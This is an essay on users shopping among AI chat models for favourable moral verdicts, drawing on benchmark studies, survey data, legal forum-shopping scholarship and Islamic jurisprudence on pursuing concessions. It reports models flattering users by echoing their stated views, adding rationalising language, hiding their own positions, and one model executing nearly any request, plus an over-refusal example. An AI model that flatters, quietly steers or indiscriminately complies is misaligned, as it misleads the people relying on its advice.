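# Forum shopping for moral answers among AI models with different values

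## AI models with different values, and users who can choose among them

Forum shopping means choosing where to take a question based on the answer one expects to get. In law, the phrase describes litigants who file suit in whichever court seems most likely to favor them. Normative forum shopping applies the same practice to questions about what a person may or ought to do. The practice is much older than the phrase. Islamic, Catholic and Jewish jurists argued for centuries about believers who went from one authority to the next until somebody gave permission. People can now do this with AI chat assistants. Someone unsure whether to report a colleague can ask ChatGPT, then Claude, Gemini and Grok, and act on whichever answer suits them best.

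Forum shopping for moral answers is worthwhile only if two conditions hold. First, the models must differ in their moral answers more consistently than chance would produce, since otherwise a user could get a different answer by asking the same model again. Second, switching between models must take little effort or money.

### How a model comes by its values

The assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large amount of writing. At that stage a model will continue a sermon as readily as a sales pitch. Its developer then trains it further, usually on human feedback. People compare sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Both the raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them influence the result. Some developers also publish a document describing how they want the model to behave,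 and use it in training. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. After release, the business that builds a product on the model (the operator) can add standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Users can add instructions of their own. *Value settings* here means the dispositions that result from this training and these instructions, and that determine what a model approves, discourages or refuses.

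Developers' published specifications do not fully determine which values a model puts first. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examines twelve leading models' answers to more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another. Where the models disagreed most, answers violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The paper attributes this to principles that contradict each other or leave too much to interpretation. Model families also differed systematically in the values they put first, even where their developers had similar training objectives, so some of the differences between models are probably unintended.

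Instructions can then move a model some way from its trained defaults. CivAI's web page *AI Opinions* lets visitors compare their answers to ethical and political questions with those of 20 models, and the same model answers differently depending on the role it is given. Two products that run on the same model may therefore give different advice.

### How far the models differ

*Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) tests models as agents in 100 scenarios, giving them simulated tools, such as a customer database or a code repository, so that they have to act as well as talk. In every scenario, the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. For instance, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline, or a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to get a minor into a cancer study. Three judge models read the record of the tested model's actions and assign it, by majority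 vote, to one of several prewritten response types. A type scores +1 if it is consequentialist (it judges acts by their results), −1 if it is deontological (it judges them by duties and rules) and 0 if it is a compromise that both theories could accept. Evasion, incompetence and refusals that neither theory would endorse are counted separately.

*Same prompt, different morals*, a trade press report in The Decoder, describes a comparison of models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude models were the most deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would have violated a deontological principle, and it differed most from its rivals on honesty, refusing tasks rather than lying. Claude's constitution sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones, so in this case the published document and the behaviour match. xAI's Grok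 4.2 was at the opposite extreme and carried out almost anything users asked, with little moral reflection. OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied on the user's preferences and largely avoided moral language. A system prompt to think in terms of duties, or of outcomes, changed the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more than that of any other model.

The exact ranking deserves some caution. The default judges are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from companies whose models were under test, although the judges never see which response type carries which score. Brady and Mandel's public repository holds results for Opus 4.7 only. They wrote every scenario to force a conflict between rule and result, so their figures describe hard cases and don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

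Most people who bring a moral question to a chat assistant want advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice newer models give, using 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposed answers. The researchers first made each of six models pick a side six times and treated the result as the model's own position, meaning its behaviour under a forced choice rather than an inner belief. Then, in fresh conversations, a simulated user presented the question, mentioned leaning towards one side and asked for help thinking it through. The researchers ran this for both sides, and two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to the side it favoured.

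From a pair of such scores they worked out who was steering. Count a score as positive when the reply favours the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the user leans the same way as the model, and *b* the score when the user leans the other way. The pull of the model's position is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the pull of the user's is (*a* − *b*)/2. A model that always backs the user has *a* = 4 and *b* = −4, so its own pull is 0 and the user's is 4. Pradhan and colleagues call that compliance. A model that gives its own view regardless has *a* = *b* = 4, which they call conviction. These are the averages on the policy questions:

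| Model (developer) | Pull of the model's position | Pull of the user's position | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

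Ministral, Qwen and GPT went along with whatever view the user brought, while Claude and Muse mostly abstained. Grok pushed its own view hardest, though its averages are milder than the paper's description of it as overriding the user. They imply scores of about +2.9 for users who agreed with Grok and +0.1 for users who did not, so those who disagreed got roughly neutral replies overall. The same calculation for Ministral gives +3.3 and −2.7. Grok could be much blunter on single questions. All six of its replies on cancelling student debt opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

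All six models argued either side at close to full strength when the researchers asked for the best argument for it, so differences in ability do not explain the spread. Three of the models have downloadable weights, which allowed the researchers to examine their internal activity. Even in Ministral, whose policy replies followed the user almost perfectly, a simple classifier could identify the model's own side from this activity with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. A value setting therefore has at least two parts, which side the model favors and how much of that shows in its replies, and models that seem alike in conversation can differ in the first. For example, when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Claude on 4 percent, yet both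 abstained at the same rate.

Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy. Claude, which abstained on most political questions, came down firmly against an executive's use of a competitor's secret information, whichever way the user leaned. A user who wants backing for a political opinion can often get it by stating the opinion to a compliant model. On a moral dilemma, stating the desired answer works less well, and switching models should matter more. The user will seldom learn why the advice changed, because 85 percent of the replies that criticised the user's position, across all topics, did not mention that the model had a view of its own. All of these scores come from AI judges and were not checked against human ratings, and each type of request used a single English template, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

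AI models also disagree about everyday conduct. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault, and had seven models choose among the forum's five verdicts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha ranged from −0.64 to 0.33 between pairs of models and from 0.37 to 0.89 between repeated runs of the same model. Every model therefore agreed more with itself than with any other, as one would expect if the differences were settled in training. In one post, which the researchers picked partly because the verdicts varied widely, the writer had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency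 contraception for an anxious 18-year-old sister. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the writer, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the writer, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters.

The models would have seemed more alike to a user than these numbers suggest. The most negative values involve small open models with unusual verdict patterns, such as Llama 2, which blamed the writer alone in 79 percent of cases. Among the four commercial models, alpha lay between 0.13 and 0.33, but alpha corrects for agreement that arises only because two models favour the same common verdict. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each cleared the writer in nearly nine cases out of ten, so they must have agreed on at least three-quarters of the posts, and a person who consulted both would usually have received the same answer.

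A model's verdict also depends on how the dilemma is presented. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) returned to the forum with later posts and four later models, and rewrote 2,939 dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict. Trivial edits flipped 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is mostly the noise expected from asking twice. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent, mainly in ambiguous cases. When they changed only the task instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, two structured formats gave the same verdict just 67.6 percent of the time. Any comparison that uses one format, including their own earlier one, may therefore attribute to a model's values what is partly an effect of the format. A user can also sometimes get a new verdict from the same model, though not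 reliably the one they hoped for, since narrators who added that they had done nothing wrong were often judged more harshly.

AI models may offer less variety than a group of human advisers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum. Ten values made up 81.6 percent of the values models mentioned, while the top ten made up only 35.2 percent in people's answers. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares four inexpensive models from different companies with human commenters on 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships. All four models tended to hedge and console where the top-voted human comment told the writer what to do. On posts about abuse or danger where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving, the models recommended it about half as often as people did. Reddit's voting rewards bluntness, so advice from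 friends and relatives would probably fall somewhere in between. Van Nuenen suggests safety training on human feedback as one plausible cause. If that is right, a method that most developers use is making their models more alike, even though each company's own choices still create differences.

### What it costs to ask another model

Many regular users already have access to several models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chat platforms in late 2025. The 170 active users who gave complete data had used an average of 2.83 platforms over six months. More than half had used three or more, and only 17.6 percent had used just one. The team recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used an assistant daily, so the figures describe enthusiasts. Using several platforms over six months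 also does not mean that anyone put the same question to two of them.

Awan and colleagues say switching takes negligible effort, since a user need only open another browser tab. They infer this from how many platforms people use and did not measure it. Price, at least, is a low barrier, since at least half of the respondents on each of the seven platforms had free accounts, including 51 percent for ChatGPT and 78 percent for Grok.

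A small interview study suggests that losing personal context can also discourage people from switching models. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people aged 23 to 29 who regularly used at least two models, had them keep a diary for four days and then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and turned to others as needed. Four sometimes stayed with the familiar model because a new one would lack information about their background. One of them, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew about his passion for birds, "but Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". Advice on a family quarrel or a friendship depends heavily on background, so this obstacle may be greatest for the personal questions on which a second moral opinion would be tempting, whereas a dilemma that fits into one paragraph is easy to paste into another model.

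The participants switched models for practical reasons. One model wrote better, another handled long documents better, or a quick one was enough for a trivial job. Some watched their spending. Several checked one model's claims against another's, and one would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask what it thought, to provoke a debate. A moral shopper would also go from one model to another, but these participants wanted to catch errors. The reasons in the survey were mostly practical too, with interface design, answer quality and recommendations from others among the main attractions. Both studies therefore show that people have the opportunity to shop for moral answers, but leave open whether they want to. The exception is Grok, whose users, only 26 in the survey, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

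## What counts as shopping for a moral answer

Lawyers mostly use "forum shopping" as a reproach. Juenger explains in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International* that they usually mean a litigant has unfairly exploited the rules on where to sue to affect the outcome. The practice is common enough that Judge Skelly Wright called it "a national legal pastime", and not everyone condemns it. Bookman (2017) argues in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* that choosing among courts in different countries can give people access to justice, help enforce regulations through private lawsuits and prompt legal reform. She thinks US courts have exaggerated the evils of the practice and set the barriers to it too high. Because lawyers disagree about this, a definition should leave open whether shopping is wrong.

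The anthropologist Keebet von Benda-Beckmann took the phrase "forum shopping" from international law and used it in a 1981 article about a fishpond dispute in Bukit Hijau, a Minangkabau village in West Sumatra, Indonesia. People in a dispute there could go to the courts, the police, the civil administration, or customary bodies ranging from the lineage to the village leadership, all with overlapping jurisdictions. She called the choice among them forum shopping because disputants based it on the outcome they hoped for, "however vague or ill-founded their expectations might be". Lund (2021) points out in *Forum shopping and shopping forums* that the parties largely agreed on whose pond it was and who had done what, and hardly argued about the norms, but disagreed about which institution had the authority to say what those actions meant.

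Von Benda-Beckmann also found that forums shopped for disputes, using them for their own, mainly political, ends. Some alternated between judging a dispute and being a party to it. Lund explains this by mutual recognition. Institutions need claimants because a claimant who asks an institution to confirm a right also confirms its authority to do so.

People can shop among forums even when the forums do not compete for cases. *Forum-shopping in criminal law* (Arfiansyah and Bedner, 2024) examines Gayo, in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where national, customary and Islamic criminal law overlap. It found that village officials, police and prosecutors steered cases of sexual offences into whichever system suited their aims, which were mainly to protect victims and juvenile offenders, but that the forums did not seek out cases. Users could likewise shop among AI models whether or not the companies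 try to attract them with permissive answers.

A legal ruling affects an opponent, who can object to the forum or try another one. Someone who asks a model whether an act would be wrong usually has no opponent in the conversation, and the model's verdict binds nobody, so it has an effect only if the person relies on it. For moral questions, the definition of forum shopping therefore has to include what the person does with the answer.

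### Five conditions

Normative forum shopping among AI models has no standard definition. The following conditions extend von Benda-Beckmann's account to questions about what a person may or ought to do:

- Advisers with different value settings give different verdicts on the same question.
- The person can predict those verdicts, at least roughly, or can sample them by asking.
- Going from one adviser to another costs little.
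- The person settles on a verdict because of what it permits or forbids, whatever the reasons behind it.
- The person then treats that verdict as permission.

People can shop for a moral answer when AI models disagree, their answers are predictable, and consulting another model costs little. The cost can vary, since litigants who pay lawyers a good deal to get into the right court are still shopping. A shopper differs from other people who use several assistants in how they select a verdict and use it.

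It can be fairly easy to predict which model will give the answer a user wants. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports the verdicts of three models on everyday dilemmas, with the same five options as the Reddit forum. GPT gave the verdict that clears the writer and blames the other side in 79 to 85 percent of its first answers, Claude in about 55 percent and Gemini in about 51 percent. A user who had noticed this pattern could go straight to GPT for that verdict, and anyone else could try all three models in a few minutes.

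There is also evidence that people treat a model's verdict as permission. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly sought an assistant's approval for their spending, dating, careers or substance use, with questions such as "is this okay". Many then adopted its prescriptions as their own standards without further moral reasoning. The study describes dealings with a single assistant, so it doesn't show how often people compare several.

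The closest earlier concept in AI ethics is "digital ethics shopping", which Floridi (2019) warned of in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* after more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI had appeared within two years. Companies and public bodies engaged in it mix and match principles from these documents to justify what they already do. People who shop among chat assistants have a similar motive, but they choose a verdict on a particular act, often before doing it, rather than general principles after the fact.

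### Practices that look similar

People seeking a sincere second opinion also ask another adviser, but they give an unwelcome answer as much weight as a welcome one. One useful test is whether the person would have kept asking if the first model had said yes. Someone who seeks a second opinion only after a refusal is checking for mistaken refusals but not for mistaken approvals.

Having the models debate each other does not necessarily remove the problem. In the debates in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT changed its first verdict on 3.1 percent of the dilemmas against Claude and on 0.6 percent against Gemini. Against GPT, Claude changed its verdict on 28.2 percent and Gemini on 41.2 percent. GPT, the model most inclined to clear the writer of blame, was also the least likely to change its verdict, so a user who staged such a debate would often have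 ended up with GPT's verdict.

Someone who chooses a long-term adviser for their shared values also knows roughly what the adviser will say. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, used this to argue that nobody can hand a moral decision over to someone else. During the war, a pupil had asked him whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. The pupil could have consulted a priest, but some priests resisted, some collaborated and some waited to see how things would turn out. By picking one, he would have "decided beforehand the kind of advice he was to receive".

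If Sartre is right, all advice-seeking is partly shopping, but timing matters. A person who chose an adviser years ago is bound by the adviser's verdicts on questions that neither of them foresaw. Sartre's pupil already had his question when he chose Sartre, which is much closer to shopping, although Sartre told him only that he was free to choose. A user's commitment to an AI model is tested when its answer is no. Somebody who uses Claude because they care about honesty, and who accepts its objection to a convenient lie, is not shopping. They would be shopping if they took only that question to Grok, and a habit of doing so would resemble what Muslim jurists called pursuing concessions.

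Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, use the term personalised alignment for a model that adapts its outputs to an individual. They distinguish this from a user "shopping" among models for the one closest to their community. They compare personalisation to a bespoke suit and choosing a model to buying a suit off the peg. The user of a personalised model may never learn that another verdict was available, and so may not have chosen between verdicts at all. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless think that models fitted to one person share many risks and benefits with models that small communities choose for themselves.

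Personalisation is harder to distinguish from shopping when users do it deliberately. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model steerable if it faithfully reflects a perspective that the user specifies. Suppose a user tells such a model to answer as a consequentialist because a consequentialist would allow the act in question. This counts as shopping even though the user hasn't switched models, because a model's value settings depend on instructions as well as training.

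A boycott, by contrast, is about the company. Someone who cancels a subscription over a developer's business deals has made a moral judgment without consulting its model, and would leave even if the model gave the answers they wanted.

Someone who rephrases a question until a model gives the answer they want is exploiting that model's inconsistency without changing its value settings. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user brought one of 200 dilemmas to GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised at least one consideration for the act and one against it. They varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the two considerations, whether these came in one message or two, whether the user stated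 a view, and whether the user also talked about the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, also scored all the advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample check, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time.

The irrelevant remarks didn't change the advice of any of the four models, but no model passed every test. Presenting the considerations in the opposite order reversed the advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages reversed it in 10 to 24 percent. When they were split, the later consideration had more influence, so a user hoping for a yes could mention the objection first and the argument in favour second.

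Just stating the desired answer had less effect. It moved the GPT and Gemini models by 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale on average, and by as much as 75 percent in single cases, but had no significant effect on Claude. Replies contained rationalising language more often after the user had stated a view, and a judge model described some of it as meant to let the user proceed with a "clear conscience".

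A user who rephrases a question to one model may have the same motive as one who shops among several, but the two practices call for different remedies. If developers trained every model to give the same verdict however a question was worded, rephrasing would stop working. Users could still shop, because one model's verdict could differ from another's.

Users can also change the question in two other ways that are easy to confuse with rephrasing. The first is to add a relevant fact, which moved the average score by up to 0.66 points in Tennant and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, as it should have. If the fact is invented, the verdict doesn't apply to the user's own case. The second is to ask for an argument instead of advice. An argument doesn't give the user permission if the model would argue just as readily for the other side. In one example from Pradhan and colleagues, a user leaned towards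 one of two programming tools. The model Qwen3.8-27B argued for that tool without a flaw when asked to make the case for it, but argued for the other tool when asked to help decide.

### Hard cases

Suppose a seriously ill patient asks three models about ending treatment. Comparing their answers to factual questions, such as those about survival rates or side effects, is ordinary checking. When the patient asks whether it would be wrong to stop, the number of models consulted doesn't show whether this is shopping. If an objection from one of them could still change the patient's mind, the patient is looking for second opinions. If the patient has already decided and keeps asking until a model says that stopping would be all right, all five conditions hold. Few people would blame the patient for that, because the decision is the patient's own, both choices may be defensible, and the model's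 approval may provide only comfort. Floridi defines ethics shopping as a malpractice, and defining shopping for moral answers the same way would condemn this patient too.

A user who leaves a model because it refuses too much often has no moral question. A novelist whose assistant will not write a murder scene already thinks novels may contain murders. Switching to a model that will write it serves a purpose much like the access to justice that Bookman defends. But a refusal can also raise a moral doubt. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter to a tenant, and the model declines because the letter would mislead. If the landlord had not thought of the letter as misleading, and then takes another model's willingness to write it as proof that it is fine, the landlord is shopping for a moral answer. Willingness is weak evidence of approval, since a model like Grok 4.2 will carry out almost any request.

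A strict verdict on one act often permits another, so someone who looks for the strictest answer is shopping if it lets them do what they already wanted to do. A woman who asks whether it would be wrong to lend money to an unreliable brother, and keeps asking until a model says yes, has obtained permission to turn him down. Someone who collects condemnations of a partner's behaviour may want permission to retaliate. An anxious person who only wants to be on the safe side falls outside the definition, because the strict answer does not give them permission for anything.

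### The arithmetic of asking several models

Suppose that five advisers each permit an act with probability 0.3, independently of one another. All five forbid it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so at least one permits it 83 percent of the time. A majority permits it only 16 percent of the time, and all five do so 0.2 percent of the time. In general, if *n* independent advisers each permit the act with probability *p*, the chance of at least one permission is

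1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A shopper who stops at the first permission, or after five refusals, asks 2.8 advisers on average. Finding a prohibition is even easier, since at least one of the five advisers forbids the act 99.8 percent of the time.

A single model could satisfy these assumptions. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 30 percent of that population approved of the act, a user who opened five fresh conversations would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

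Models from different companies, on the other hand, tend to agree, which reduces the gain from asking several. One simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability *ρ* all the models give the same verdict, as if a single model had decided for all of them, and that otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between any two models' verdicts is then *ρ*, and the chance of at least one permission becomes

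*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With five models and *p* = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation between models | At least one permits | A majority permits | All five permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.39 | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.78 | 42% | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The two middle values come from experiments. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) is more relevant because it had five leading models give yes-or-no moral verdicts on 100 scenarios. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, a rough estimate of *ρ*. The models agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios and split on 21, mostly three to two or four to one. The formula is crude but fits these data fairly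 well, predicting about 18 splits. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports similar agreement, with pairs of leading models choosing the same ethical label 91 percent of the time.

These averages probably understate how often a shopper can get the answer they want. The models were unanimous on 79 scenarios, so asking more than one of them would not have helped. On the other 21, at least one model said yes and at least one said no, so a shopper could have found either answer. People presumably shop for answers to questions they find difficult, and models are more likely to disagree about those.

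Correlation also weakens an honest poll more than it hinders a shopper. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

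Someone shopping for a moral answer needs only one model to give the answer they want, and one model can still differ from the rest even when the models' answers are strongly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A person with a legal question can't take advantage of this because they don't know which model to believe, whereas someone shopping for a moral answer already knows which answer they want.

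*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. If moral verdicts follow the same pattern, a shopper gains little by switching between two versions of Claude, and switching between any models may help less as they improve.

Selection biases the result even if no adviser is biased. Suppose each adviser's estimate of how acceptable an act is equals the right value plus a random error that averages zero. (Those who doubt that moral questions have right answers can substitute the verdict the person would reach after full reflection.) The average of five such estimates is correct on average, but the most favourable of the five tends to be too favourable, because the shopper tends to pick whichever adviser erred furthest towards leniency. With normally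 distributed, independent errors, the most favourable of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the most favourable of five by 1.16. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved more generally that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. A moral shopper has several estimates of one act instead of one estimate for each of several acts, but choosing the highest has the same effect.

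Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which also show where the shopper's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose each adviser is independent and right 70 percent of the time, and so permits an acceptable act with probability 0.7 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3. If the person starts out undecided, at 50 percent, one adviser's permission raises the probability that the act is acceptable to 70 percent. Learning only that at least one of five advisers permits it raises the probability to just 55 percent, because a shopper would hear that 83 percent of the time even about an unacceptable act. If the permission came from the third adviser, after two refusals, and the person counts all three answers, the probability falls to 30 percent. If the advisers were correlated, the refusals would count for somewhat less. It was reasonable to ask a third adviser, but a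 mistake to give the answer as much weight as if it had come first.

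## Seeking the most lenient ruling in Islamic law

Muslim jurists have disagreed for more than a thousand years about which acts are lawful, and for nearly as long about how ordinary believers may respond to that disagreement. A believer who learns that one school of law forbids an act and another allows it can follow the school that allows it. Jurists call this pursuing concessions (*tatabbu' al-rukhas*) when someone does it on question after question. It is the closest historical parallel to asking one AI model after another until one says yes. The jurists had human advisers in mind, so applying their arguments to AI takes some inference.

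### How four schools could all be valid

Jurists derive Islamic law mainly from the Quran and from hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Some points are beyond dispute, such as the duty to pray five times a day. On other points, the texts are ambiguous or of doubtful authenticity, or do not mention the case. Ahmad (2026) explains in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that legal theorists distinguished definitive from presumptive evidence and regarded disagreement as a normal result of careful interpretation.

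The four surviving Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) are named after jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries. They agree on the fundamentals, differ mostly on details, and came to accept one another as legitimate. A well-known hadith promises a judge who tries hard two rewards for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. A jurist could therefore think a rival school was mistaken and still believe its followers were doing their duty.

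Respect for other schools could make people stricter. Quadri (2021), in *Intellectual and Practical Caution as Grounds for Legal Pluralism*, traces the maxim "evading disagreement is recommended" through several centuries of Shafi'i writing. The standard example is a traveller's prayers. Shafi'i jurists let travellers shorten some prayers on a journey of at least two days, and also let them combine certain prayers, saying them together. Hanafi jurists required shortening, but only on journeys of at least three days, and did not allow combining. A careful Shafi'i would therefore pray in full on a two-day journey, and on a three-day journey would shorten the prayers but say each at its own time. Both schools would accept the result. One jurist reasoned that the other side might be right, and another praised people who believe chess is permissible but avoid it in case it is not. Someone who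 applied the maxim to several AI models would do only what all of them accept.

Jurists held that laypeople had a duty to ask a mufti, a jurist qualified to answer legal questions, rather than weigh the evidence themselves. Unlike a judge's ruling, the mufti's answer, called a fatwa, is a nonbinding opinion. Legal theorists never settled what a layperson should do when two muftis disagreed. Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), who wrote a manual for muftis, lists five views: take the stricter answer, take the more lenient one, follow the more learned and trustworthy mufti, ask another mufti and follow the answer that mufti supports, or choose freely. Some jurists thus allowed a layperson who happened to get conflicting answers to take the more lenient one, but someone who pursues concessions looks for conflicting answers in order to do this.

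Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), one of the most influential Sunni thinkers, thought a layperson had to follow the better jurist. He compared the layperson to the parent of a sick child. If two doctors disagree and the parent goes against the one they think more skilled, the parent is at fault. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a layperson may not pick whichever school's opinion they find most pleasant on each question.

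Even a fatwa from the right mufti does not relieve the questioner of all responsibility. Al-Khatib's *Consult Your Heart* examines two hadiths that seem to make a person's conscience a source of moral judgment. One tells the believer to "consult your heart", and a common version adds that this holds even if others have given a fatwa. The other describes sin as something that "rankles in your chest" and that you would hate others to see. The questioner knows things that the mufti does not, including why they asked. But people can also mistake what they want for what their heart tells them, so believers still have to decide when to trust it. Yaqeen Institute's August 2026 essay *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars* treats conflicts between the heart and a fatwa as a recurring dilemma.

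### Hardship and leniency

The word *rukhsa*, "concession", has two meanings, and people who argue about pursuing concessions sometimes switch between them. In legal theory, a concession is an exception that God grants because of hardship, while the ordinary rule stays in force for everyone else. For example, a sick person may postpone the Ramadan fast, and a starving person may eat otherwise forbidden meat. The exception lasts as long as the hardship, and every school of Islamic law recognises it.

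In the phrase "pursuing concessions", a concession is an opinion more lenient than another school's. The Shafi'i school, for example, permits anyone to eat horse meat, hungry or not. A person who follows that opinion doesn't need an excuse, as long as a jurist holds it. An AI user does something similar by taking an unchanged question to a more permissive model, rather than telling a model about a real hardship.

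Some cases involve both meanings. A Hanafi who shortens a prayer when two days from home relies on an exception for travellers that all the schools accept, but on terms that the Hanafi school rejects.

### The case against pursuing concessions

Later jurists often repeated a story about the Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tadid, who reigned from 892 to 902. The caliph showed the judge Isma'il ibn Ishaq a book that collected the lenient opinions of many scholars, with the evidence for each. The judge called its author a heretic. The caliph asked whether the reports in the book were false. The judge said they were not, but that the scholars who allowed intoxicating drinks had not allowed temporary marriage, and those who allowed temporary marriage had not allowed music or intoxicating drinks. He said that every scholar makes mistakes, and that anyone who collects them all will lose their religion. The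 caliph had the book burned.

Even earlier scholars had given similar warnings. Sulayman al-Taymi, who lived in Basra in the eighth century, said that a person who took every scholar's concession would gather every evil in themselves. His Syrian contemporary al-Awza'i said that whoever takes up scholars' rare opinions leaves Islam. These sayings contain little argument, but they suggest that even if each opinion in the book is defensible on its own, following all of them could lead to a life that none of the scholars would have approved. This is easy to miss when looking at one question at a time.

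Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), a jurist from Cordoba, went further and claimed a consensus among scholars that it was a grave sin to seek out lenient interpretations that had no support in the Quran or the Prophet's practice. His contemporary Ibn 'Abd al-Barr also claimed a consensus against taking every scholar's concession. The charge was serious because Sunni jurists treat a consensus of scholars as proof.

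The claim is weaker than it looks. Ibn Hazm's wording covers leniency without textual support, but people who pursue concessions usually take opinions for which some qualified jurist did offer such support. He also rejected following any jurist without knowing the evidence, so by his standards a layperson who blindly followed a strict opinion was also doing wrong. The fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist Ibn Amir al-Hajj doubted that there was any consensus, pointing out that scholars had transmitted two conflicting reports of whether Ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, considered people who pursue concessions sinners.

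Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a Maliki jurist from Granada, did not need a consensus, because he gave an argument. In his main work on legal theory, *al-Muwafaqat*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. God gave people the law to free them from the rule of their own desires, so that they would serve him by choice.
2. Someone who takes the lightest ruling on every disputed question is choosing rulings by desire.
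3. On those questions, then, desire decides what the person does.
4. So wherever jurists disagree, the law no longer binds that person.

The second step holds even if the believer is following a qualified jurist, as a layperson should. They would have followed a different jurist if that one had been more lenient, so the jurist's learning has no influence on what the believer does. Al-Shatibi thought a layperson with two conflicting fatwas was in the same position as a jurist with two conflicting pieces of evidence, and had to look for a reason to prefer one. A layperson cannot judge the reasoning but can often tell which mufti knows more, and whether a mufti lives by what they teach.

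He supported the third step with a logical argument. Suppose one jurist forbids an act and another permits it. If a believer may follow either jurist, the believer may do the act or not, which is what the permissive jurist says. Freedom to choose between the two opinions therefore amounts to adopting the permissive one, and only people who wanted to refrain anyway will follow the strict one. Likewise, if people may act on any leading AI model's verdict, they may do anything that at least one of those models permits.

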